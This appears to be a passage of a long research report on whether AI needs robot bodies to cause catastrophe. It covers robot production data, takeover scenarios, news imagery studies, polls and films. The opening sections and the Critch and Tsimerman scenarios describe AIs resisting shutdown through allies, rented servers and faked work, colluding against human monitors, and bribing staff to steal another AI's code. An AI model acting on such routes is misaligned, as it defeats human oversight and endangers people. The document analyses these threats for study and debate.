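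An AI could also keep people working. Cotra asked Lee to imagine unskilled workers wearing cameras and earpieces, with an AI telling them what to do. Lee agreed that this could in theory support an AI-run society a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hoped people would refuse. Luisa Rodriguez's interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo includes a similar idea, in which AI coaches unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones.

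Cotra suggested that thousands of human workers might be enough if millions of robots did most of the physical work. Lee thought tens of millions more likely, because the last 1 per cent of many jobs needs a person on the spot, at a particular mine in Chile or up a particular telephone pole. Even 80 million people would be only 1 per cent of the world's population, so an AI could in principle depend completely on human workers and still survive the deaths of most people. But it would need survivors with the right skills in the right places, and a pandemic does not spare people according to their trade. The survivors also might not turn up for work.

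The remaining reply is that people will build the robots for ordinary reasons. Car makers want cheaper welding, and warehouse operators want faster deliveries. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI companies to put their systems in charge of fleets of robots without any prompting, and the longer AI takes to become very capable, they argue, the more robots there will be for it to control. Lee's slow timetable therefore partly supports this reply, though the reply still depends on someone building the robots.

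### Robots in 2026

There are already a lot of robots, but hardly any could replace a maintenance engineer. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), from the industry's trade body, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), reports a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59 per cent of them in China, and the IFR expects 655,000 installations in 2026. An AI that broke into a car plant's network might gain control of several hundred welding arms, but none of them could leave the building.

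Humanoid robots are much rarer. About 7,000 were sold worldwide in 2025, according to an IFR press release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). That figure includes only robots taller than 140 centimetres sold for commercial and professional work, not for research or entertainment. Most do specialised jobs, and they often need a person to operate them remotely. The IFR lists safety standards, the cost of training and maintenance, and the lack of a strong business case as obstacles to wider use.

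The use of remote operators shows that the robots are not yet good enough to work alone, as Lee says. But an operator at a screen is a remote worker, and Karnofsky lists operating robots from a distance among the things AIs could do. An AI that took over the operator's job would still have to work with the robot's clumsy hands.

Robot production has risen very fast in 2026. The Chinese company AgiBot had made 20,000 humanoids by September, according to its own figures in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Its rival Unitree reported making about 18,000 two-legged humanoids by August (Gasgoo, *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date*, 2026). A third Chinese firm, PrimeBOT, went from its 5,000th robot to its 10,000th in two weeks, according to Zhang's *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*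 (2026). Its robots are consumer machines for places such as homes, shops and schools.

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots are being shipped. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three counts for the first half of the year. Two research firms put worldwide shipments at 19,100 and at more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. The second firm calculated that shipments had almost quadrupled in a year.

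Lee thinks that replacing human workers would take between 100 million and a billion robots. If manufacturers make 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double their output every year, they will have made 100 million by the end of 2036, about when Cotra expects self-sufficiency. This simple extrapolation assumes that every robot still works. Lee objects that today's humanoids cannot do enough and do not last, and a hundred million machines with those faults would need a huge number of people to repair them.

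For now, an AI that wanted physical work done would usually do better to hire a person. People who make the remote-worker argument therefore treat robots as a later tool rather than a precondition. The AI could act through people while companies kept building robots, and would need the robots only when it wanted to manage without people. If it never wanted that, or did not care about its own survival, it might not need them at all. Cotra adds that very advanced AI might skip robots and develop tiny self-copying machines based on biology, though Lee suspects that such technology would take decades.

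### Scenarios written to answer "But how?"

People who hear warnings about extinction often ask, "But how?" Critch and Tsimerman (2025) try to answer in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* with five stories in which all or almost all people die. They sort the stories by who, if anyone, intends to kill: nobody, states, institutions, a few individuals or AI itself. They present the stories as possibilities and give no probabilities.

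Robots or drones play a large part in four of the five stories, which may be unexpected on this side of the debate. In the story without any intent to kill, robots become useful assistants, then workers, then legal persons and voters. Solar panels gradually replace farmland because machines are better customers than people, and most people starve. In the story about states, armies replace soldiers with drones and program them to retaliate when an enemy crosses a line. One automatic response sets off another until the war is global. In the story about institutions, robotics companies fight their own governments, and one of them releases a disease. Only the story about individuals has no obvious need for robots. In it, a small group uses AI to rehearse an attack in simulation until the plan works.

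In all four of the stories with machines, people build them for profit, convenience or defence, so no AI has to build a body in secret. That supports the reply about robots made for ordinary reasons, but the stories also depend on robotics advancing very quickly. In the first, humanoid robots become common from 2027 and eventually make up about 2 per cent of the human-shaped figures in big cities. In a city of eight million, that would be roughly 160,000 robots, several times the number shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026.

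The story about AI itself comes closest to the remote-worker argument. In it, the public is wary of general-purpose AI and does not let it act on people without their consent, so companies confine it to special facilities. The AI runs businesses from there by sending instructions to human employees. Many of them realise that robots could do their jobs if the law allowed it, and Critch and Tsimerman describe such an employee as "a kind of physically embodied rubber stamp". A ban on robots in public does little to reduce the AI's influence, because the employees carry out its decisions.

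The crisis begins with a simpler AI that runs a social media service. It emails a robotics company to ask for machines that will play sports on camera, and the company supplies them cheaply for the publicity. Later the AI sends one of these robots with a bag of cash to bribe an employee of another company into stealing a more powerful AI's program code. The robot makes the bribe more frightening, but a human courier could have delivered the cash. The two AIs take over the internet and many of the world's robots, a minority of people side with them, and a world war follows. The AIs build enough robots to run an economy without people only after they win the war.

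### Routes and resistance

The main weakness of the case is that it shows an AI without a body would have ways to act, but not that any of them would work against people trying to stop it. Karnofsky is open about how speculative this part is. He writes only that enough AIs working together could probably find a way to stop people switching them off, and he offers allies, rented servers and faked work as examples of how they might do it.

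Having many routes to a catastrophe helps an attacker. If an AI had ten independent routes, each with a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent. The 2 per cent is only illustrative, because nobody has a good way to measure the real figure. The attempts would also probably not be independent. A failed one might lead governments to inspect data centres and banks to freeze accounts, which would make later attempts harder.

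People would have AI on their side too. Companies could use some systems to watch others, and governments could use them to find security holes before attackers did. Karnofsky answers that this balance of power fails if the AIs collude against us. Whether they would depends on their goals and how well we can monitor them, and depends little on whether they have bodies.

In Critch and Tsimerman's last story, more than half of humanity rejects the AIs' rule, goes to war and loses. The only reason given for the defeat is that the other side had the AIs' help.

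## The case against robot pictures in the news, and how common they are

Researchers, designers and journalists who campaign against pictures of robots say the pictures give readers wrong ideas about who controls AI. They also say such pictures are everywhere. The second claim is easier to check, and researchers who have studied news pictures disagree about it.

### What the critics object to

Much of the criticism comes from Better Images of AI, a non-profit organisation in London that commissions alternative pictures from artists and lets anyone use them for free. Its guide for people who choose or make pictures, *Better Images of AI* (Dihal and Duarte, 2023), draws on a year of discussions with over 100 people from technology, the media, research, policy and the arts.

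Critics of these pictures object mainly to the robot's human shape. A machine with a face and hands looks as if it acts of its own free will, and the more it looks that way, the less readers think about the people who built it and should answer for what it does. Suppose a bank's software unfairly turns down loans, and a newspaper illustrates the story with a robot at a desk. Readers may blame the AI, although developers chose the data it learned from and the bank's managers chose to rely on it.

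Dihal and Duarte also think that pictures of humanoid robots encourage "misplaced fears about AI overthrowing or replacing humans". A picture of a robot working through equations on a blackboard makes human-like intelligence, or even superintelligence, look imminent, which draws attention away from current problems. Their argument is partly dated, because the guide calls AI technologies highly specialised. That was a fair description of most AI in use when the guide appeared, but it fits today's general-purpose models badly, since one model can write code, translate a contract and plan a holiday.

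The AI Snake Oil newsletter's *Generative AI models generate AI hype* makes the point about responsibility more bluntly, complaining that robot imagery "obscures the fact that AI is a tool and doesn't have agency", when most of the articles concerned are about finding patterns in data. "Tool" is an awkward word for an AI agent that works through a long task unsupervised, but a company still decides to start the agent, so the question of who should be responsible for it remains. *We need better AI imagery for better science communication* (Chubb and Çetin, 2022) also criticizes robot imagery for hiding human agency, and makes the same criticism of glowing brains and blue backgrounds.

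The website AI Myths distinguishes two faults that critics often confuse. An "inappropriate" robot is a good picture used in the wrong place, such as R2-D2 from *Star Wars* above an article about small businesses. AI Myths calls these pictures harmless in themselves and often funny. A "terrible" robot would be a bad picture anywhere, because the robot has breasts for no reason, is white by default, or wears headphones in a call centre. The site cites the anthropologist Beth Singler, who collected 79 pictures of a human hand reaching towards a robot hand, imitating Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*. The human hand was white in all 79 and male in 78.

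For editors, AI Myths has one rule, which is to print a humanoid robot only with an article that is explicitly about humanoid robots.

Journalists have practical reasons for using robot pictures. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, Maggie Mustaklem of the Oxford Internet Institute says that nobody would put a photograph of a pear above an article about apples, yet newspapers put robots above articles about language models. She doesn't think reporters are being careless. Stock picture libraries offer little else for AI, and reporters seldom have a say in the final picture. The Better Images of AI library doesn't cover every need, and Mustaklem found nothing suitable there when she needed pictures for a healthcare client.

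### Too much fear or too little

In late February 2026, the German news magazine Der Spiegel ran a cover story, "Deadly Intelligence", that compared the rise of AI to the invention of the atomic bomb. The cover showed an AI-generated robot head, half human face and half metal skull, with one glowing red eye. The following month, the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin published a reply, *Forget the “killing machine”* (2026), which argues that the face is there to make AI frightening, because "only what looks like an agent can be feared like one".

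In its essay, HIIG accepts that the systems in the article exist, including language models used for cyberattacks, AI-guided drones over Ukraine, autonomous combat jets and Chinese robots. It objects to presenting them as a single creature that slips out of human control. In its view, machines do not simply act, because people build them, deploy them and supply their goals. HIIG worries more about "creeping dangers", such as biased data in credit scoring, or software that draws up shift rosters by criteria hidden from workers.

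Armstrong and the Future of Life Institute dislike the robot for nearly the opposite reason, because they think it hides the danger of extreme intelligence with the wrong goals. Someone who agrees with them could accept Der Spiegel's headline and reject only the picture, whereas HIIG rejects both. The cover story quoted Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent. HIIG replies that there is no scientific way to assess such figures.

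The two camps would probably also disagree about what to print instead. Dihal and Duarte ask that a picture show what an AI system can do "and nothing more". That rule would prevent an article about an AI that might help somebody make a virus in ten years from showing the AI doing it. They also want pictures to include the people who make and use AI. A safety researcher might prefer a picture of a server hall with no people in it, since the worry is about AI that people no longer control. Both camps could accept the guide's advice to be specific, which for an article about hackers and the power grid might mean a photograph of a substation.

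Critics do think that robot pictures hide a physical danger when the subject is weapons, although that danger still comes from a machine with a body. Dihal and Duarte say that pictures of androids with guns mislead people about what lethal autonomous weapons look like, and Nadibaidze (2024), in *Visuals of AI in the military domain*, calls for alternatives to the humanoid "killer robot". Someone watching for a metal soldier might pay little attention to a small drone. HIIG adds that governments have been negotiating over lethal autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention since 2014, and that talk of killing machines distracts from the negotiations.

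Not all the critics think the pictures frighten people. Dihal and Duarte say that blue, the usual colour of AI pictures, nudges people towards acceptance and resignation. Vrabič Dežman (2025), in *Images of AI*, suggests that glowing blue interfaces and humanoid robots may help technology companies by making the spread of AI seem inevitable. Both effects are possible, since an armed android might alarm people while a smiling blue assistant reassures them, but each would need its own evidence. Vrabič Dežman did not try to measure the effect on the public, and even writes that the images "have left few fooled". Other researchers have tested experimentally whether pictures change what people believe about AI, and the critics' case depends heavily on the results.

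### What six German titles printed

Researchers usually measure how common a kind of picture is in the news with a content analysis, which counts what appears in a defined set of texts or pictures using fixed coding rules. One of the most detailed on AI is *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, 2025). It examined print articles from six German quality newspapers and magazines, ranging from the left-leaning taz to the conservative Die Welt and including Der Spiegel. Each article had "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the headline or subtitle and at least one picture.

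The study covered 2019, which the German government had named its science year of AI, and the period from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to the end of October 2023. The sample contained 589 illustrated articles with 818 pictures, most of them from the second period. Three people recorded what each picture showed. A photograph of a scientist beside a robot counted as two objects, a human and a robot.

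| | 2019 | 2022/23 |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrated articles | 125 | 464 |
| Pictures | 150 | 668 |
| Objects in the pictures | 219 | 1,009 |
| Humans, share of objects | 44% | 45% |
| Robots, share of objects | 16% | 7% |
| Computers, share of objects | 9% | 13% |
| Humanoids, share of robots | 80% | 97% |

People appeared in the pictures far more often than anything else, and they were usually the people in the story, such as a researcher or a company's chief executive. Robots fell from 16 to 7 per cent of objects, and computers overtook them. But almost all the remaining robots were humanoid, the kind the critics complain about.

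These percentages are shares of objects, and robots would make up a larger share of pictures. If no picture contained more than one robot, the 67 robots of the second period appeared in about 10 per cent of its 668 pictures, and the roughly 35 robots of 2019 appeared in about 23 per cent of 150 pictures. The number of robots almost doubled while their share of pictures fell by more than half, because the papers published much more about AI. A regular reader of one of the six titles would still have seen only about eleven robots in the second period, or roughly one a month.

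The critics have a stronger case if portraits of people who work on AI are left out. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues say that 37 per cent of the objects in 2019, and 23 per cent later, were attempts to show the AI itself. If those figures include all the robots, as they seem to, robots made up about 43 per cent of those attempts in 2019 and about 30 per cent later.

Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the pictures suited the articles. In the second period, only 8 per cent of articles on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, had a robot picture. About 11 per cent of articles on AI in general did, down from 19 per cent in 2019. They conclude that the mismatch critics describe is not a striking feature of these papers.

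Robots appeared most often with articles about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The team counted these pictures as largely suitable because engineers use the method in robotics. That may be slightly generous, because engineers also use it to train chatbots and programs that play board games, which have little to do with robots.

The team suggests that robots declined because journalists had begun using ChatGPT and stopped imagining AI as an autonomous machine. The pictures fit this explanation, since ChatGPT and computer chips were the most common computer images in the second period. But the study compared only two periods, so it can't rule out other causes, such as a change in what the articles were about. More than half of the later articles mentioned generative AI, compared with 11 per cent in 2019.

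### Why other studies give robots a bigger part

In *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025) used software to group pictures from AITopics, a website that collects news about AI, by visual similarity. They then looked through the ten resulting groups and interpreted them. According to a summary by Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, robots were the most common type of picture and became more common between 2015 and 2019.

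The release of ChatGPT cannot explain the whole difference between the two studies, because their results already differ for 2019, when robots came a distant second to people in the German papers but ranked first on AITopics. The type of publication is one likely reason. A national newspaper can send a photographer to meet the professor it is interviewing, whereas a small website on a deadline may use the first stock picture that fits. A site devoted to AI probably also carries more news about real robots.

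The study's method may also have affected its result. Software that groups pictures by appearance might put a speaker on a stage, a portrait and a crowded office in three different groups, while most white humanoids on blue backgrounds would end up in one. Robots could then be the largest group even if more of the pictures contained people. It is hard to tell whether this happened. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues complain that the study's data is hard to judge because it doesn't name all the news outlets or their countries, or explain the automated coding in detail.

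Yeqing Kong's 2019 comparison of two newspapers, which the German team also summarises, is closer to the German results. People appeared in 72 per cent of the AI pictures in the New York Times and 85 per cent of those in China Daily. Pictures that showed an AI application typically showed a humanoid robot. A 2018 paper by Lisa Meinecke and Laura Voss is sometimes cited for the claim that the media routinely use robots to illustrate AI, but it seems to rest on selected examples rather than a systematic count.

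The largest collection comes from Spain. *Las fotografías que ilustran las informaciones sobre inteligencia artificial en los medios* (Gai and Sainz de Baranda Andújar, 2024) analysed 6,466 photographs from articles about AI on four news websites between 2017 and 2021. The study was about gender, so it recorded whether the main figures were male or female. It counted humanoid robots along with people, so it is impossible to say how many robots there were. But 38 per cent of the photographs showed neither a person nor a humanoid, and by 2021 that share had reached 43 per cent.

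The German team could be right that robots are rare across all articles about AI, even if they are a familiar sight in articles about its dangers. In *Robots and Code*, Krause (2024) looked at how selected articles in the German quality press illustrated the risks and dangers of AI between January and September 2024. Krause observes that journalists writing about these dangers use science fiction's stock images, including robots, androids and computer code. Der Spiegel, whose 2026 cover HIIG attacked, was one of the six titles in the German team's count.

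The frightening articles matter most for understanding how people judge catastrophic risk. Readers learn nothing about how AI might kill people from a chief executive's portrait above a story about chip exports. But neither study reports how common robots are in articles about danger. Krause chose particular articles, so they can't show what is typical. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues put about a fifth of their pictures in a group concerned with risks, but did not report how many of those contained robots. They also gave every picture equal weight, so a magazine cover counted the same as a small photograph on an inside page.

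### What the libraries and search engines supply

Critics often invite people to type "AI" into a search engine and look at the results. Dihal and Duarte's guide reproduces a page of Google Images results for "artificial intelligence" from January 2023. When Vrabič Dežman ran the same search from Amsterdam two years later, it still returned human brains, white humanoid robots and a lot of blue.

AI Snake Oil made a rough count of robots in pictures of AI soon after the release of Stable Diffusion, an early program that draws pictures from written descriptions. On the stock library Shutterstock, 11 of the first 20 results for "artificial intelligence" contained robots or humanoids. AI Snake Oil then gave Stable Diffusion four descriptions, generated 20 pictures for each, and found humanoids in over 90 per cent of the pictures for each description. When the testers asked for AI in healthcare,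 19 of the 20 pictures contained humanoids and only one had anything to do with healthcare. When they typed "machine learning" instead, the robots disappeared, but most of the pictures were unusable.

The test is small and old, and image generators have improved a lot since. The way they depicted AI had changed less by January 2025, when Vrabič Dežman asked ChatGPT for a picture of artificial intelligence and got a metallic humanoid with a glowing, transparent brain.

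Stock pictures are part of the reason robot pictures are so common. Developers trained the early image generators partly on stock libraries, and the output sometimes included a library's watermark. People then publish the generated robots online, where developers may collect them to train the next model. Search engines add to the repetition by favouring the kind of picture people already use. Vrabič Dežman thinks the robots persist more because of this loop than because of any intention of the artists, many of whom are anonymous and work in poorer countries.

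Eleven of twenty pictures on offer at Shutterstock contained robots or humanoids, but robots were only 7 per cent of the objects pictured in the German papers in 2022/23, because an editor can ignore the library and use a photograph of the person in the story. Critics who judge by search results will therefore tend to overestimate how many robots newspaper readers see. People who get their pictures of AI from company websites, conference slides and social media may see many more, but none of these studies counted pictures from those sources.

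The counts are also getting old. The German count ends in October 2023, and a second German project, on eight titles after the launch of ChatGPT, was unfinished when Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues published theirs. Chinese companies are now making humanoid robots by the ten thousand, so many robot pictures from 2026 will be ordinary news photographs, which even AI Myths would allow. A useful count will have to separate these photographs from the robot pictures that editors still put above articles about chatbots.

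## What people picture when they think of AI

Americans now think of chatbots more often than anything else when they think of AI. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults which technology came to mind first and let them answer in their own words. Twenty-nine per cent named chatbots, either in general or by brand, while 8 per cent named robots or science fiction.

Not all of that 8 per cent pictured a robot. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) puts robots and science fiction in one category, and mentions *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* among the films people named. The AI in *2001*, HAL 9000, is a spaceship's computer that kills most of the crew by controlling the equipment around them, so someone who thinks of HAL pictures dangerous AI without a robot. Others may have been thinking of robot vacuums. *Americans and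 AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly one adult in ten in the same survey had one with AI features.

Some people who pictured robots may also have been counted in other categories. Seven per cent named images and videos, 6 per cent generative AI or language models, 4 per cent the internet or technology in general, and 3 per cent search engines. Another 4 per cent expressed a negative view of AI, and they could have been picturing almost anything. These categories and the two largest add up to 61 per cent, so 39 per cent of people gave rarer answers or none. The question also asked for a technology, which probably made people more likely to name products.

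### Earlier answers

Robots were more prominent in a British survey from before ChatGPT. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reported on 1,078 people who completed an online questionnaire for the BBC. Those who had heard of AI were asked how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who gave a description, 156 (25 per cent) mentioned robots, while 42 per cent described computers doing things such as learning, thinking or making decisions, a better result than the researchers had expected.

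The paper's abstract says that a quarter of people thought AI "meant robots", but the count is of people who mentioned robots. Someone who wrote that AI is software that helps robots find their way around would be counted without having confused the two. The 25 per cent figure also excludes everyone who gave no description, including roughly 300 people who had heard of AI. The 156 people counted make up about 14 per cent of the whole sample.

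When they had to explain AI to somebody else, only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six named the film *AI: Artificial Intelligence*, two *The Terminator* and two *Star Trek*. Films may still have influenced people's answers, since they can pick up an image from a film and forget where it came from.

In August 2023, nine months after the launch of ChatGPT, YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens to define AI in their own words, then to choose which of ten options was closest to the type of AI that had come to mind (*AI Technologies*, 2023). The most common choice was "robotic automation systems" at 20 per cent, ahead of text generation tools at 13 per cent and customer support chatbots at 10 per cent.

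Robots came first partly because of how YouGov divided the list. ChatGPT is a chatbot that generates text, so people thinking of it could choose either of two options, which together got 23 per cent. Virtual personal assistants, a third kind of software that people talk to, got another 9 per cent. The phrase "robotic automation systems" also suggests a car factory more than the Terminator, and businesses use the similar phrase "robotic process automation" for office software that copies figures from one program to another.

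Older people chose the robotic option more often. It was the choice of 25 per cent of people aged 65 and over and 22 per cent of those aged 45 to 64, compared with 16 per cent of those aged 30 to 44 and 19 per cent of those under 30. The difference between 19 and 25 per cent could easily be chance, because the youngest and oldest groups had only about 200 people each. The age difference is much clearer for text generation tools, which 21 per cent of the youngest group chose and only 5 per cent of the oldest. Older Americans may have chosen robots more often in 2023 because they had less reason to think of ChatGPT, not because they were especially attached to robots.

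YouGov also used AI to find common themes in what people had written before they saw the list. Chatbots, robots and virtual assistants came up most. In another poll that month, 76 per cent of people recognised a customer-service chatbot as an example of AI, and 69 per cent recognised a self-driving car as one. So many of those who thought of robots first must have known that AI could also be a program on a screen.

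YouGov used a shorter list in March 2024, with the plain word "robots". Robots got 21 per cent and chatbots 19, a difference well within the margin of error (text generation, listed separately, got 12 per cent). In the same poll, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), only 4 per cent said they had used robots in the past month, compared with 22 per cent for chatbots, so most people who thought of robots first can't have got the idea from using one recently.

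### Whether people treat AI and robots as the same thing

People can picture a robot when they think of AI without believing that AI and robotics are the same. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 US adults in June 2018 to test what they understood by the terms. The survey randomly assigned each person one of four terms: AI, automation, machine learning or robotics. Each person then picked, from ten applications such as Google Search and driverless cars, the ones they thought used that technology. If people treated the four terms as synonyms, they would pick each application about equally often whichever term they saw.

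The word made a difference for nine of the ten applications. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* reports F-statistics, which compare the differences between the four groups with the variation within them. If the word had no effect, the value should be near 1. It was 37.3 for Google Search and 55.7, the highest of the ten, for industrial robots used in manufacturing.

The exception was "social robots that can interact with humans", with a value of 1.05, meaning that people connected these robots with AI about as readily as with robotics. A talking robot is also much closer to the robots of science fiction than a welding arm is, so the distinction disappeared only for the kind of machine that critics of robot pictures complain about. Careless answers may have blurred the result a little, because some people who saw the word "robotics" did not tick even the items with "robots"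 in their names. But the same people also answered about industrial robots, where the difference was large.

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to give the best metaphor for how AI works by completing the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". They recruited about 1,000 people in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, and kept 11,790 answers after removing those that looked as if a chatbot had written them. Software grouped the answers by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 common metaphors.

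Robots accounted for 886 answers, or 8 per cent. Tools and brains accounted for 10 per cent each, search engines for 9 and assistants for 8. The robot group included the Terminator, but also answers such as "a robot that tries to think", which may refer to a lack of feeling rather than a body. Metaphors are also awkward evidence that people picture AI as a robot, because somebody who says that AI is like a robot may be implying that it isn't one.

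The robot metaphor became more common during the study. The correlation between its monthly share and time was about 0.7, where 1 would mean a perfectly steady rise and 0 no trend. This measures how steady the rise was, not how large. Comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants also became more common, while comparisons with computers and search engines declined. Cheng and colleagues conclude that people had come to see AI as warmer and more human-like. Robot metaphors could have become more common as part of that change, even if the belief that AI has a body did not.

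The people who mentioned robots also didn't sound particularly frightened. Cheng and colleagues used software to score each answer's warmth, meaning how close its wording came to words for friendliness and trustworthiness. Robots ranked twelfth for warmth among the 20 metaphors, but their average score was still on the warm side. Only the thief, a metaphor for AI that copies artists or takes people's jobs, had a cold average.

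### Why the figures do not form a trend

Put in order of date, the figures seem to show robots fading from people's minds as chatbots arrive.

| Source | Country and date | Task | Robot answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave and colleagues | UK, published 2019 | Describe AI to a friend | 25% of descriptions |
| YouGov | US, August 2023 | Choose from ten types of AI | 20% |
| Cheng and colleagues | US, May 2023 to August 2024 | Give a metaphor for how AI works | 8% |
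| YouGov | US, March 2024 | Choose from six types of AI | 21% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US, February 2026 | Name the first technology that comes to mind | 8%, with science fiction |

The first and last surveys differ in almost every way, so the fall from 25 to 8 per cent doesn't measure a change over time. Cave and colleagues surveyed people in Britain and counted a robot anywhere in a description, even if the person had mentioned computers first, whereas Pew asked Americans for a single first thought. If Pew had asked people to describe AI to a friend, more of them might have mentioned a robot.

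Lists also produce different answers from open questions, because people pick things from a list that they would not have thought of themselves. This happened in polls about the causes of human extinction. Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024 to write down the three most likely causes, and estimated that 9 per cent of the public would mention AI. When YouGov had offered a list a year earlier, about 17 per cent had chosen AI or robots. The list did not raise every figure, as climate change got 58 per cent in the open question and 38 per cent from the list. A similar effect could explain much of the gap between the 21 per cent who chose robots from YouGov's list in 2024 and the 8 per cent in Pew's survey.

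The two YouGov polls are the easiest to compare, since the same company gave a list to the same population seven months apart. They show no decline, although even their wording changed, from "robotic automation systems" to "robots". The study of metaphors covers the same period and found that robots appeared more often.

Some decline since then is still likely, because chatbots have become familiar. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 44 per cent of US adults said they used ChatGPT, up from 34 per cent a year earlier. The share who had heard at least a little about chatbots rose from 72 per cent in August 2024 to 87 per cent in February 2026. But about half of adults still didn't use chatbots, and humanoid robots have begun to appear in shops and news reports in large numbers, which could push the share of people who think of robots first back up. To measure the change, pollsters would have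 to repeat an old question word for word. Pew first asked its question in 2026, so it has no earlier results to compare.

In every survey, at most a quarter of respondents thought of robots first, or mentioned them at all, when describing AI. Critics who say that the public imagines AI as a robot are therefore right about only some of it, though 8 per cent of American adults is more than 20 million people. The low figures are more consistent with the German count of newspaper pictures, in which robots were much rarer than people, than with the white humanoids in stock libraries.

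### When the question is about danger

All these questions were about AI in general. People who use ChatGPT may well name it first when a pollster asks about AI, but picture a robot soldier when asked about human extinction. A survey of first thoughts would record only the chatbot, not the image that matters most for judging physical catastrophe.

A few of the British descriptions from 2019 express fear of AI, some mentioning robots and some not. One person described AI as "scary robots", which gave the paper its title. Another feared that "we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over", without saying what the AI would look like. About 8 per cent of the descriptions expressed anxiety, although nobody had yet been asked about risks. Many of these anxious descriptions were single words such as "creepy", which could refer to a robot, a camera or a talking phone.

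Cave and colleagues also asked whether people had heard various stories about the future of AI. Forty-four per cent recognised a takeover story, the idea that AI might let "computers" become more powerful than us. The wording did not mention robots, although some people may have pictured them as they read.

Rethink Priorities came closer to the right question by asking what might end humanity, but it grouped answers about robots with answers about AI. A person who wrote "killer robots" and a person who wrote "AI taking control of nuclear weapons" would both have counted towards the 9 per cent. Because people answered in their own words, the original answers could still be sorted to show how many people mentioned robots without being prompted. If the share in the sample matched that estimate, there would be about 130 answers to sort, which would take an afternoon.

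YouGov's polls on human extinction combine robots and AI in a single answer option. In August 2025 the company asked 1,128 US adult citizens to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Sixteen per cent chose "Robots / artificial intelligence", compared with 55 per cent for nuclear war and 15 per cent for volcanoes and tsunamis. The results cannot separate people who fear software from people who fear only robots. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which contains the results, labels the question as "tracking", meaning that the company repeats it to follow changes over time. Keeping the same wording makes the results easier to compare, but the pairing of robots and AI may already be out of date.

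The answers by age show how little can be learned from the combined option. In 2025, 21 per cent of people under 30 chose it, compared with 11 per cent of those aged 65 and over. The age pattern was the reverse in 2023, when the oldest group was the most likely to think of robots. Perhaps older people picture robots and therefore take the danger less seriously, or perhaps they worry more about other things on the list, such as pandemics, which 31 per cent of them chose. The two polls had different samples, so nobody can check whether the people who pictured robots were the ones who did not choose the combined option.

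In March 2025, YouGov asked about extinction without mentioning robots, in another poll called *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It found that 37 per cent of people were at least somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". People can be somewhat concerned about a danger without ranking it among the three most likely ways for humanity to end, so the higher figure doesn't show that leaving out the robots more than doubled the worry.

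A fair test of the wording would ask half the sample about "artificial intelligence" and the other half about "robots / artificial intelligence", and change nothing else. Zhang and Dafoe did something similar in 2018 with the milder statement that a technology needs careful management. Some people saw "AI" in the statement, some "robots" and some both. More than eight in ten agreed overall, and the wording made no detectable difference. It might matter more in a question about extinction, because almost everyone can agree to careful management whatever they picture.

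Even that test would only measure the effect of a word. A researcher could find out what people picture by asking them to describe, step by step, how AI might kill a very large number of people, then counting how many accounts require the AI to have a robot body. Drawings would be less reliable because a robot is easier to draw than a computer program. Someone thinking of hacked power stations might still draw a robot to show that AI was responsible.

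A robot army may just be the first example that comes to mind, so people would have to be asked separately whether AI could do the same harm without a robot body.

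## Whether films and pictures change beliefs about AI

An AI with no body causes the catastrophe in *The Terminator* (1984), although people who say that the public imagines AI as a robot often blame the film. Skynet, a computer network that runs America's defences, starts a nuclear war that kills most of humanity. One character explains this in a few lines, saying that the network decided "in a microsecond" to exterminate people. The humanoid robots come afterwards, to hunt the survivors.

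The sequels add details that would fit in an essay by Karnofsky. In the second film, Skynet fires missiles at Russia because it expects Russia to fire back at the United States, so another country's weapons do much of the killing. In the third, the heroes break into a site to find Skynet's central computer and discover that there isn't one, because the program has spread across thousands of servers. A viewer who remembered these plots could explain how software could kill without a body and why nobody would switch it off.

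The robot became the emblem of the Terminator series even though Skynet, a computer system, causes the catastrophe. The first film's origins help explain why. Its director, James Cameron, developed the horror film from a feverish dream about a metal torso dragging itself out of an explosion, holding kitchen knives. The robot also gave the film its title and Arnold Schwarzenegger his part, while Skynet did not appear on screen until the fourth film, in 2009. A newspaper can illustrate the story with a metal skull, which readers recognise at once, whereas a picture of Skynet would show computers.

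### Films in which the AI has no body

*WarGames* (1983) came out a year before *The Terminator* and earned more in cinemas, about $125 million worldwide against $78 million. Its AI is a military supercomputer that receives control of America's nuclear missiles after many officers refuse to launch during a drill. When a teenage hacker starts what he thinks is a game, the computer shows its operators a Soviet attack that isn't happening, and it later tries to work out the launch codes for itself. The staff can't unplug it, because losing the computer would trigger a launch. The film includes all three of the ways RAND's team considered that AI might start a nuclear war: a place in the decision chain, false data and unauthorised control.

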